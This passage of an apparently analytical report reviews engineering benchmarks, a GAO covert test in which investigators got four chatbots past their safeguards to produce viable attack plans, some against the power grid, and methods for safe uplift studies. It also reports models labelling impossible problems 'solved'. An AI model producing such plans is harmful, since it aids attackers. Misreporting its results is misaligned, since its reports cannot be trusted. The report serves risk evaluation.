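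These tests measure whether a model can calculate forces from a clean description. In the studies by Geng and colleagues, the loads are steady, the materials are perfectly elastic and the layouts are rectangular. In a collapse, steel bends permanently, concrete crushes and floors fall. Harder tests are appearing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 15 models and 17 programming tasks, some of which involve structures in motion or materials whose response depends on how they were loaded before. But even a perfect score on all 17 tasks would not show that a model can choose which part of a building to check for failure.

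### Problems that cannot be right

One part of judgement is noticing when the information is inconsistent. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on this, including some of the newest available in October 2026. They turned off tools and web search where they could, so the models mostly had to do the mechanics themselves.

Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each solved all 52 standard problems. On 25 harder problems, which combine two kinds of behaviour that textbooks treat separately, scores ranged from 0 to 25, and seven models solved at least 22.

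The researchers also wrote 30 pairs of problems, each made up of a valid problem and a version changed to make it impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by about 3.5 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 millimetres. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not mention that a problem might be faulty.

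GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Among the other models, those that solved more problems did not reliably reject more of the impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 harder problems but rejected only seven impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the harder problems and rejected 28 impossible ones.

Three recent Claude models together missed 12 of their 90 impossible problems, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. A person who read the whole reply would see the warning, but a program that read only the final status would not.

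How the problems were presented also affected the results. The researchers retested four models from one provider, this time offering "flawed" as a status and asking for an explanation. Three of the models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

A model that catches contradictions could help an engineer reviewing a bridge. The inspection engineer who reportedly saw the bowed plates on the I-35W bridge noticed a contradiction and explained it away. However, Yang and Wang's models were given every relevant number, whereas the people who rated the bridge had no calculation of the plates' capacity. A model given the same documents would have had to request one.

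### Reading drawings and judging damage

Engineers usually work from drawings rather than written descriptions. A drawing may give a beam's size in one part of the sheet, its position in another and an exception in a note at the edge.

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 377 questions about 107 complete engineering drawings. An answer received credit only if all of its essential content was correct. The best of 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65% and scored 48.89% on architectural drawings. Every model did worse on questions that required evidence from several parts of a sheet.

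Part of the difficulty is seeing the detail. Four models averaged 36% when they received the whole sheet, and 49% when the researchers added enlarged, overlapping sections of it. In a sample of mistakes, 47% came from failing to reconstruct the relations between parts, and 12% from misreading a local detail. Those relations matter for finding failure points because they make up the load path.

A system with a narrower job does better. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, 2026) describes a system that converts framing plans, which show the columns and beams of one floor, into draft computer models. It takes measurements using fixed geometric rules. An AI model can then propose only certain kinds of corrections, each of which must pass further checks. On 50 plans set aside for testing, the system found 92% of the columns, 89% of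 the beams and all of the walls and braces, with few false detections.

The same program drew both those plans and the ones the researchers used to develop the rules, so the test doesn't cover scans or plans from another office. A draft that lacks one beam in nine may be a useful start for an engineer who will check it, but it is a poor basis for deciding which members a building could lose and still stand. A missing beam can make a sound structure look fragile, or hide a member that others depend on.

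*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about photographs of cracks, collapses, slope failures and similar problems. The models averaged 81% on multiple-choice questions about likely hazards, causes and repairs. They averaged 48% on questions about what a picture showed, such as the amount of damage, its location and the material affected, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers suggest that the models did better on the first kind of question because they can often answer it by combining the image with general knowledge.

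The models did worst at ranking cases by severity, averaging 24%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro best at 38%. The task was largely a numerical puzzle, so the low scores are not direct evidence of poor engineering judgement. The models had to infer the scoring rule from a few scored examples, then pick the most and least severe cases in a new set. An experienced engineer who didn't know the rule might struggle as well. The two models with the highest overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were also more than a year old when the results appeared.

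*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline across several branches of engineering. Accuracy fell as problems moved from recalling facts to open-ended modelling, where models performed well below humans. Minor changes to a problem also reduced accuracy.

### A search on a textbook grid

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a grid reliability benchmark, is the closest to the subject of failure points. It used a standard test system with 39 buses, which are junctions where lines, generators or customers connect. The system has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. The task was to find the pairs whose simultaneous loss would put the most stress on the rest of the grid, as a planner would before deciding what to reinforce.

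An AI model received a summary of the grid and a set of analysis tools, but it could run an exact check on only 80 of the 1,035 cases. The limit imitates the conditions on larger grids, where nobody can check every combination. A grid with 1,000 components, for example, has 499,500 pairs. After its checks, the model submitted a list of up to 20 cases. A program hidden from the model had already calculated all 1,035 cases and identified the 20 most severe.

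The main score was the share of those 20 cases that the model both checked and listed, so a model that did this for six of them scored 30%. Correct guesses that it hadn't checked didn't count, and neither did serious cases that it found but didn't list. The researchers repeated the test on eight variants of the grid with slightly different supply and demand.

| Searcher | Average share of the 20 worst cases | Average checks used, out of 80 |
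|---|---|---|
| Best simple script | 52% | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 80 |
| Random choice | 8% | 80 |
| Command-R | 2% | 19 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 28 |

Random choice scores 8% because 80 checks cover about 8% of the cases. GPT-5.5 clearly beat that, but its scores varied widely across the eight variants, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for its average runs from 11% to 49%, so the script's lead is probably real, at least on this grid.

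GPT-5.5 had the means to match the script, because every model had access to the tool behind the script's choices. But it lacked a good way to decide how to use its 80 checks, which is closer to judgement than to calculation. The other simple scripts recovered between 0% and 23%, so a conventional program with a poorly chosen method could also do worse than GPT-5.5.

The weaker models failed in more basic ways. Command-R found 13% of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of the eight tests. Mistral-Nemo used about a third of its checks and repeated some of them.

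The models were also allowed to adjust generators in advance to make the grid safer, but no language model tried this. One script made such adjustments, which reduced the stress from the 20 worst cases by about 8%.

A grid owner needs most of the list, so the share recovered is a sensible score for defensive work. It is less suitable for assessing misuse, where one serious case might matter more than a complete list. On average, the worst case GPT-5.5 found was 96% as severe as the true worst, compared with 93% for random choice, so the model added very little by that measure.

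The benchmark uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, and it scores only the immediate effect of losing two components, not any cascade that might follow. Mylonas and colleagues call it a pilot and say they did not intend it as a final ranking of models.

### Leaving the arithmetic to the solver

Other work on grids supports the lesson from beams that a model should leave the arithmetic to a solver, which for a grid is a program that calculates power flows. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without a solver on standard test grids. When GPT-5.5 calculated the power flows itself, its average error per line was about 3 megawatts on a 14-bus grid and 99 megawatts on a 118-bus grid. With a solver, the error was 0.0025 megawatts on both.

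A solver helps less when the model has to decide what to do. The same tutorial describes an agent, built on the older GPT-4o, that tries to repair a grid after a fault by proposing a change, simulating it and trying again. It fully repaired the grid in 17 of 39 scenarios, compared with three for a model that had one attempt and no simulator. Its success rate fell from 62% on the 14-bus grid to 46% on a 30-bus grid and 23% on a 57-bus grid.

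In *RestoreBench* (2026), seven models tried to fix grid cases that the solver could not solve. Models with tools generally did better than plain chatbots, but coordinating several agents often cost more without consistently improving the results. The researchers ran each combination only once, partly because the full evaluation cost about $978, so small differences between models mean little.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a project at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, put a chat interface in front of ordinary grid software. All six models the researchers tested found the cheapest safe way to run the generators in a 118-bus test system every time. The researchers could check those answers against the solver's, but they had no reference answer when they asked which line outages mattered most. Five models gave the same list. The sixth replaced one entry and reported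 a more severe overload, so either it had made a mistake or the other five had missed something.

In a sample session from the project, the generators' reported output was about 370 megawatts short of demand, which can't be right for a working grid. The agent's reply pointed out the discrepancy and suggested ways to check it, but it began by announcing that it had solved the case, much like the replies that Yang and Wang collected.

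*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) gives the clearest example of good calculation with poor judgement. Four AI agents ran three kinds of planning study, mostly well. But in a study of possible outages, they struggled to decide which outages were critical and missed a case where the solver could find no workable way to run the grid. They also gave more weight to cost than to whether the grid could operate at all, because the instructions mentioned cost first. A power engineer would know that a case with no workable solution often means a possible blackout, which is far worse than higher costs.

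The researchers think that more specific criteria in the agents' reference material could fix the problem. They may well be right, but whoever supplied the criteria would then be making part of the judgement.

### From test cases to real facilities

Most of these benchmarks give the model everything it needs, but much of that information is missing or restricted at a real facility. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PowerBench* that real operational data from power grids are confidential, so they built their own dataset to test whether models could find and combine evidence from connected sources. The best model answered 74.2% of the 300 questions correctly, even though the dataset contained the necessary evidence.

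Real drawings are also worse than the ones in the tests. Li and colleagues excluded incomplete or blurred sheets and kept only those a person could read reliably. The file on an old bridge may contain faded copies and several revisions, and may lack any record of a later repair. Even a perfect drawing shows only what the designer intended, so it omits any rust that has formed since.

Small errors also add up. Suppose an analysis depends on ten details from a set of drawings, and a model reads each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. A benchmark would mark the other 65% as wrong, but a user at a real facility has no answer key to check against. Even expert simulators often give different predictions of how a failure would spread.

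These obstacles are smaller for a facility's owner, who can give a model the original calculations and check its answers on site. So on realistic tasks, the same model should be more useful for protecting a facility than for harming it, if the owner is willing and legally able to share the data.

### Why the scores are a floor

Almost all the models in these tests are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The beam study used Llama-3.3, and the best language model in the 39-bus search was GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of Yang and Wang's 25 harder problems, while seven other models solved at least 22. In about a year, published results went from a model that often failed on simple beams to four that made no mistakes on 52 standard mechanics problems. Models are clearly improving, though these two results can't show how fast because they come from different models and different problems.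 *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tests models that people can run on their own workstations, also reports that performance in mechanics keeps rising with release date.

Better elicitation would raise many of the scores without newer models. Enlarged sections of a drawing added 13 percentage points in Li and colleagues' test, and specialised tools added 61 in Qin and colleagues'. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get from a model should include such help.

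The published scores are therefore safest to read as a lower bound on what current models could do on the same tests, not on how they would perform at a real facility, where the data are worse. Familiar test cases may also inflate the scores. Rojas and colleagues randomly altered the loads and generator settings in their standard grids because the originals had probably appeared in the models' training data.

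### What a model adds to ordinary software

A benchmark score measures the model and its tools together, and the tools are often responsible for most of the result. An engineer who already uses SAP2000 or a power-flow solver can get accurate results without AI. On a task about scheduling electric-car charging, Rojas and colleagues' agent took about 30 seconds to return the same answer that the solver produced in less than one second. For a user who can run the solver, the agent turns a plain-English request into the right inputs and explains the output. That could save a lot of time, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

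Someone who can't use the software could gain much more. Geng and colleagues tried their plane-frame system with three architecture students who had only introductory knowledge of structural mechanics. Each student described a frame in a different style, and the system analysed it correctly in all ten runs. This suggests a person with little training can now get a correct analysis of a simple frame. However, three students is a very small sample, and without a control arm the pilot can't show how they would have done with ordinary software and a tutorial. The researchers have since put the system online for anyone to use, so it is now part of the counterfactual baseline for any newer model.

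In the 39-bus search, GPT-5.5's usefulness would have depended on the user. A planner who could run the best script would have done worse by relying on the model instead. A person who could not write or choose a script, and would otherwise have done no analysis, might have found about six of the 20 worst cases with the model. That assumes someone had already supplied the grid data and connected the tools, as Mylonas and colleagues did for the models.

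Novices probably gain most on calculation, where software can do the part they don't understand. Experts may gain more than novices from the same model on judgement. An engineer who read the four agents' outage study would have asked why it ranked cost above keeping the grid running, while a novice might well have accepted the result.

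## What did the US government's covert test show?

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, approached four popular chatbots as a malicious user might and asked for help planning attacks. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, a report dated 16 October. All four produced plans that GAO judged viable, two of them for attacks on the electrical grid. The test is good evidence that chatbots would give this kind of help, but much weaker evidence of how much the help adds to what a person could do alone.

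### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or the economy. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one aimed at causing mass casualties and the other at harming the economy through the power grid. It picked the four most used chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The published results identify the chatbot that produced each plan only by letter.

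GAO did not tell the developers about the test beforehand, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), gives more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They planned to end each test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours, even though its safeguards triggered along the way.

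GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could check safely, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO consulted a commander in a big-city fire department and a director of operational continuity at an association of electricity companies. Investigators also visited some of the places in the plans.

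GAO called information "viable" if it would probably allow a person to carry out the plan. An attacker could carry out the plan and still fail to achieve its purpose. Brinsa points out that success would also depend on things a planner can't control, such as the weather and the police.

### Hours instead of weeks

The report's best evidence of uplift is GAO's finding that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. If that is right, a model could help an attacker a good deal without revealing anything secret. GAO's finding also fits the Department of Energy's expectation that software would reduce the time and staff needed for reconnaissance.

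However, GAO measured only the first half of the comparison. It had no control arm, so nobody did the same task without AI, and the "weeks or months" are an estimate. The people who made the estimate probably had a fair idea of how long such research takes, but one figure may count hours of work and the other calendar time. Someone who does 12 hours of research at an hour each evening needs 12 days, even if the work itself is no slower.

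The measured time also ended when a plan appeared, before anyone had checked it. GAO needed experts and site visits to find out which parts were sound. A real user would also have to spend some time checking the plan, or risk acting on a wrong one.

GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were professionals pretending to know little about AI. Real beginners may get less out of a chatbot, since many of the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues never uploaded an image to a model. A more determined user might get more, because the investigators stopped once they had enough.

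### Four successes out of four

Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). GAO ran each chatbot once, on one scenario. Even under the generous assumption that the four tests were repeated trials of the same thing, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 100%. For the two grid tests alone, it runs from about 16% to 100%.

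One success is enough to show that a widely used chatbot could produce such a plan, and GAO had four. Its small sample is also enough to support Walsh's conclusion, reported by FedScoop, that the companies do not fully control their own products. Estimating how often chatbots produce such plans would require a larger sample.

Even a thousand tests with AI would not measure uplift, because uplift also depends on how often people succeed without AI. GAO remarked that the information already existed, which suggests that this baseline would be low for someone with two days and much higher for someone with several months, but this is a guess.

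The quality of the plans is also partly unknown because GAO did not test every step, for reasons of safety and time. A mistake may matter most in the steps that were too dangerous to try, so the untested steps are not a random sample.

Some of the details that GAO did check were wrong. One chatbot put roads in the wrong places, and investigators on another site visit found walls that would have blocked the view, according to the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). The chatbots' answers therefore needed checking, but that is not very reassuring, because a person could find errors like these by visiting the site.

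### Choosing a target is not structural analysis

The two grid tests are the most relevant to finding structural failure points, though they tested something different. GAO's summary of the results records whether each chatbot suggested a method, a place and a time, but not whether the chatbot correctly predicted what would happen to the rest of the grid.

A person or a chatbot can name a famous bridge as a target without knowing how it carries its load. But finding a structural failure point requires working out how the loss of one part would affect the others. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion, for example, should keep running after the loss of any single major component, however prominent.

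According to FedScoop, GAO's experts confirmed that the grid attack would have an impact. The impact could be anything from one damaged piece of equipment to a regional blackout, and these outcomes take very different amounts of knowledge to cause.

The 39-bus search by Mylonas and colleagues did test structural analysis, because a program had already calculated the consequences of every pair of failures. Without such an answer key, an evaluator can't tell whether a model chose a component through sound analysis, got lucky, or picked one the grid could easily do without.

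The user would also find it harder to catch a mistake in the analysis than a mistake on a map, because a visit can show that a road is missing but not where the power would go after a failure.

The grid results could still be harmful, since an attacker who only wants disruption may not care whether the damage spreads. GAO's test is probably better evidence about the risk of ordinary sabotage than about a model's ability to find failure points.

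### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google said that the investigators had used earlier models, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

Newer safeguards may well be harder to get past, but newer models are also more capable, so their plans would probably contain fewer mistakes. Only a repeat of the test would show which change matters more.

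Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that it takes the finding seriously and does not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from an AI system. It said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes that someone can defeat any single one. It also said it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models. That objection seems fair, because with one run each and two different scenarios, a difference between two chatbots could easily come from the scenario, chance or how hard the investigators pushed.

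According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three, or less than 1%, that fell short of its current policies. Walsh gave a similar account of a company he did not name, in which about a third of more than 300 prompts got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got a redirection towards something less harmful.

These figures are compatible with GAO's result. A user needs only a few useful answers and can combine them with others that are harmless separately, which is the aggregation problem again. If most of a plan came from answers that OpenAI would give to anyone, much of it could probably also be found with a search engine, and those answers would mainly have made planning faster. But the count does not show whether the three bad responses contained the parts that were hardest to find elsewhere.

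One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after testing had ended. When a company detects misuse this late, the user may already have a plan, but the company could still warn the police before anyone acts on it.

### What Hassan concluded

Senator Hassan said the threat "is no longer theoretical" and that, unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack.

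The test supports the first statement, at least regarding what chatbots will provide. The second is a forecast that depends on things GAO did not test, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them give up for lack of a plan, and how many would then manage to gain access and act.

Real cases offer some evidence that some violent people turn to AI. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. A leading AI company also disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried to build weapons with its model and failed. Neither example shows what these people would have managed without AI.

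GAO concluded that misuse of the technology is a growing risk to national and economic security, but made no recommendations. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks. GAO may also report further, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to it in March to request a separate review of AI and terrorism.

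### What would have made it a measurement of uplift

Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse AI, and a demonstration was enough to answer that question. To measure how much AI adds, GAO would have needed a control group with internet access but no AI. Scoring both groups after 12 hours and again after several weeks would then have directly tested the claim about hours and months.

GAO randomly assigned chatbots to scenarios, which stopped the investigators from matching a chatbot to the scenario it would handle best. To measure uplift, they would have had to randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot. Real novices would also have been better participants than undercover investigators.

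The experts should not have known which plans came from which group, and GAO should have set the passing standard beforehand. Running every chatbot several times on both scenarios would have allowed a fair comparison between models. To learn about structural failure points in particular, GAO would have had to replace the attack plan with questions about a synthetic test system, using questions that experts had already answered.

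Such a trial can be small if the effect is as large as the headlines suggested. Suppose 30% of people succeed within the time limit without a chatbot and 80% succeed with one. The standard formula gives about 12 people per group, but it is rough for groups this small, and 20 would be safer. If a chatbot raises success only from 30% to 45%, the trial needs about 160 people per group.

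## How can this be tested without creating the harm?

GAO's investigators produced four attack plans they considered viable during their test. A trial with 200 participants could produce many more, and would give some of them practice at planning attacks. Evaluators can avoid most of this danger by using fictional infrastructure, asking participants to protect it, and limiting who sees the results. But each precaution makes the test less like the threat it is meant to measure.

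### Invented power grids

Grid researchers needed invented grid models long before anyone wanted to test chatbots, because they could not share real ones. After the attacks of September 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) restricted detailed models of the US grid as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII). Snodgrass, Overbye and colleagues (2026) explain in *GridForge* that researchers who obtain these models can't publish them, so other teams can't openly repeat the work on the same data.

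*A Framework for Generating Synthetic Distribution Feeders using OpenStreetMap* (2019) notes that researchers relied for decades on a few standard textbook cases. The 39-bus grid in PowerAgentBench-SS is one such case. These cases are easy to check and compare, but they are small and lack geographical detail, and AI models have probably seen them in training.

Synthetic test systems, which are invented grids or structures that behave realistically but correspond to no real facility, can be much larger. *EPIGRIDS* (Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues, 2026) documents seven synthetic grids with 250 to 78,484 buses. The largest covers 37 US states and the District of Columbia.

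Some shareable grids are less suitable for a misuse study because researchers make them by disguising a real grid's data or by approximately reconstructing a real grid from open maps. A weakness that a participant finds in one of these might also exist in the real grid. Grids built from scratch avoid this problem, but they can still look real. Most of the EPIGRIDS cases place invented substations at the centres of real census districts, so an evaluator would do well to remove the place names and coordinates.

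To build such a grid, the researchers start with the substations and a very long list of lines that could connect them. Software then chooses how much power, p, flows along each possible line so as to minimise the total of

c × |p|

over all the lines. The weight c is proportional to the line's length, and is five times as high for a new route as for an existing line. Power must balance at every junction, and existing lines must stay within their limits. The cheapest solution leaves most of the possible lines unused, and the researchers add those with the highest flows to the grid. They repeat the process for different patterns of generation, including the loss of each generating substation, which adds loops and so some redundancy. Later steps add realistic conductors, voltages and transformers.

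Another method produces a more widely used family of synthetic grids by growing a network until its statistics match those of real grids.

### Checking that a grid is realistic

A synthetic grid first has to obey the laws of physics. Standard power-flow software can solve all seven EPIGRIDS cases, and for six of them a second program gave the same voltages to within 1%.

The test grid also has to resemble a real one. In the eastern EPIGRIDS case, each bus connects to 2.75 others on average, compared with 2.53 in the real eastern grid. In the western case, the figures are 2.78 and 2.40. The grids generated from statistics come closer, and the two that cover the same regions met 10 and 12 of 13 published criteria for realism. The EPIGRIDS cases with enough data for all 13 met between five and eight, partly because almost all of their generators are running, whereas in real grids 60% to 80%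 are.

A grid can pass such checks and still not work properly. In *GridForge*, synthetic regional grids at an early stage of construction had connection patterns nearly as regular as those of real grids. The researchers then looked for a way to run two of the synthetic grids without overloading any line. They found one in 79% of scenarios for the first grid, but in fewer than 1% for the second.

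### Would the results carry over to real systems?

The main objection to synthetic grids is that a person or an AI model might do well on them and badly on a real grid, or the reverse. There is good evidence for this concern, because two respectable methods produced synthetic grids of the same region with very different amounts of redundancy. In the eastern EPIGRIDS case, 7.8% of lines and transformers would each cut off part of the network if lost. In the rival synthetic grid, the share is 28.3%, more than three times as high.

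The EPIGRIDS cases are also easier to overload than a real grid should be, because their designers did not strengthen them against the loss of lines. In the largest case, 5,208 of the 132,788 possible single losses overload something else. Excluding one line that starts at exactly its limit removes more than half of these overloads from the count. An answer key based on this grid would depend heavily on how its designers happened to set that line.

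Cascades are even harder to test because the EPIGRIDS cases lack the dynamic models needed to simulate a fast sequence of events. *Don't go chasing artificial waterfalls* (2019) compared a common way of generating artificial line limits with a network's real limits, and found that inaccurate limits gave results unlike the real grid's behaviour.

An evaluator therefore should not present a score on a synthetic grid as a score on a real one. The objection is weaker for measurements of uplift, because both arms of a trial work on the same grid and its quirks affect both. The quirks can still matter if they make the task so easy or so hard that the arms cannot differ. Using grids from both families would be a fairly easy check. If the model helps people about equally on both, the result is less likely to depend on the grid's construction.

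Complete, consistent data make the task easier than it would be at a real facility. If people with a model fail with such data, despite proper training and enough time, they would probably fail with worse data too. Success is harder to interpret, because gaps in a real facility's data might have stopped them.

### Invented buildings and bridges

Researchers who test AI models on buildings also invent the structures they use. Geng and colleagues designed ten irregular frames and built a reference model of each by hand, while Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei used a program to draw floor plans. The two teams worked separately and had no shared standard like the grid researchers' 13 criteria, so it is harder to tell how closely their buildings resemble real ones. An evaluator could check that an invented building meets the building code and ask structural engineers whether it looks like one they might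 review.

Physical experiments provide a rarer kind of test material. Makoond and colleagues loaded an unoccupied two-storey building with sandbags, and its partial collapse gave a measured outcome instead of a simulated one. But physical tests are expensive, and because this result is public, it may already be in a model's training data.

Invented drawings are also tidier than the files on real structures. An evaluator could give some participants a complete file and others one with ordinary gaps, then see how much the model's advantage shrinks. This would partly measure how well results from invented structures carry over to real ones, though it would need more participants.

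Preparing all this from scratch for every study would be wasteful. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed mentioned standardised task libraries as an emerging solution. A shared library would make studies easier to compare, but a single leak would compromise it for every study that used it.

### Asking people to protect something

An engineer reviewing a design for robustness and a saboteur looking for a structural failure point both need to know what would happen if part of the system failed. Evaluators can therefore use a protective task instead of a harmful one. PowerAgentBench-SS did this by asking the AI model to act as a planner who has to decide what to reinforce.

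Evaluators in other fields use stand-ins too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample report on a virology troubleshooting test. The test leaves out pathogens that have been used as weapons, but the sample report justifies the test by noting that experts often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar recommendations from government bodies of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They say that when a test is only related to what evaluators want to know, evaluators should use threat models and expert knowledge to explain the connection.

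A protective task is easier to run. Engineers are more likely to agree to take part or mark the answers, and participants learn something they could use at work. The evaluator can also publish more.

Paid volunteers are an imperfect stand-in for malicious people, partly because they have different motives. Volunteers will probably stop when the session ends, while a malicious person may spend months looking for a weakness. A longer trial would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

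Another difference is the data participants have. If they have a full set of drawings, their score is closer to what an insider could do than to what an outsider could.

The protective stand-in task also provides little evidence about whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from using its abilities to cause harm. The task measures what the model can do, but a model that reviews a fictitious design may still refuse a request with an obviously harmful purpose.

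Evaluators can instead use openly harmful tasks in a fictional setting, as Gupta and colleagues did when they asked people to write plans for imaginary misuse. This is closer to the behaviour of concern, but it leaves the evaluator with hundreds of documents that may be dangerous. For structural failure points the protective task seems the better choice, because the engineering is the same and most of the extra realism would come from stages of an attack that the study isn't about. Evaluators can test refusals separately in a small study without volunteers. They would record only whether the model refused and then delete its answer, so they would not learn whether the answer would have been useful.

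### Marking the answers

Keeping the answer key private stops participants from looking up the solutions and keeps the solutions out of later models' training data. The EPIGRIDS cases have been public since 2022, so a recent model may well have trained on them. Changing the loads in those cases helps, but the layout stays the same. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests keeping part of every test set private. If a model does much better on the published part, it has probably seen the answers. There is little agreement on how much to withhold, and withholding more leaves less for others to check.

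The key can't settle every answer, because expert simulators disagree about the later stages of a cascade. Human experts should judge the rest.

People can also get answers right by luck. If five of an invented structure's 50 parts are critical, someone who names ten parts at random will find one of the five on average. To address this, PowerAgentBench-SS gave credit only for cases that the model had both checked and listed. Requiring evidence is fair in a test of engineering skill, but it can understate the risk of misuse, since a correct guess may be as useful to a malicious person as a correct calculation. Evaluators could report scores with and without this requirement with hardly any extra work.

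AI models write fluently, which can distort the grading of written explanations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that fluent or long-winded answers can raise scores without any improvement in the ability being tested. Graders may also recognise an AI model's style and work out who had access to it. A short, fixed answer form with room for a conclusion and supporting figures would reduce both problems.

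*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to describe the graders' qualifications, whether they were blinded and how often they agreed. One common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

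Experts are expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that such graders can favour models from their own family. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to test what a machine can score. In infrastructure, this would mean more questions about calculation, which models already do well, and fewer about judgement.

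### What to compare the model with

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure harmful uplift against what conventional tools already allow. For infrastructure, those tools include search engines, free structural analysis packages and power-flow solvers. If the control group had only a search engine, the uplift attributed to the AI model would include work that ordinary software can do.

The most informative design has four groups. One gets only a search engine, and the others get a search engine plus the software, the model, or both. This would show whether the model helps mainly by replacing the software or by making it usable. If each group needs 97 people, as in the earlier example of a rise from 10% to 25%, the study needs 388 people, compared with 194 for a two-group design.

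An evaluator with less money could run two arms, giving both the search engine and the software but only one the model. Novices who can't work the software will then fail in the control arm, as they would in real life, and any help the model gives with the software in the other arm will correctly count as uplift. This design can't show how the model helps, but it answers the main question of whether it helps.

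### Separating ability from refusal

A model can score low because it can't answer the questions or because it refuses to. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if they are excluded. The first figure is a better measure of the product as sold, with its safeguards working. The second is closer to the model's ability, although the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

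*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report which safeguards were active and how refusals affected the results. Ideally, they test the model both with and without its safeguards, in case someone gets past them. A 2024 Anthropic trial, which Gupta and colleagues list among earlier studies, gave 30 experts access to the ordinary Claude 3, a version trained only to be helpful, or neither.

A version without safeguards is more dangerous to keep, and usually only the developer can supply it. It is also an imperfect measure of ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions two tests in which an OpenAI model scored better with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because removing them had damaged the model's other skills. If a model rarely refuses a protective task, evaluators can measure most of the ability with the ordinary product instead.

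### Looking after participants and material

Universities and government laboratories normally require an ethics review before researchers can experiment on people. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that getting approval, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and by then the model may be out of date. Skipping the review would still be a mistake. Participants should know what the study is for and who will see their work. Ethics committees mainly protect participants, so someone with a security background should separately consider the danger to everyone else.

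Vetting participants reduces the chance of training the wrong person, but it may also exclude the people the threat model is about, leaving students and professionals. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible in any case. For protective work on an invented grid, checking identities and asking for a confidentiality agreement seems enough. Access to a model without safeguards would justify much stricter checks, like those FERC makes before it releases CEII.

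The CEII rules are also a reasonable guide to storing the study's sensitive material. This includes every conversation with the model, so the evaluator has to find out what the model's provider keeps and who can read it.

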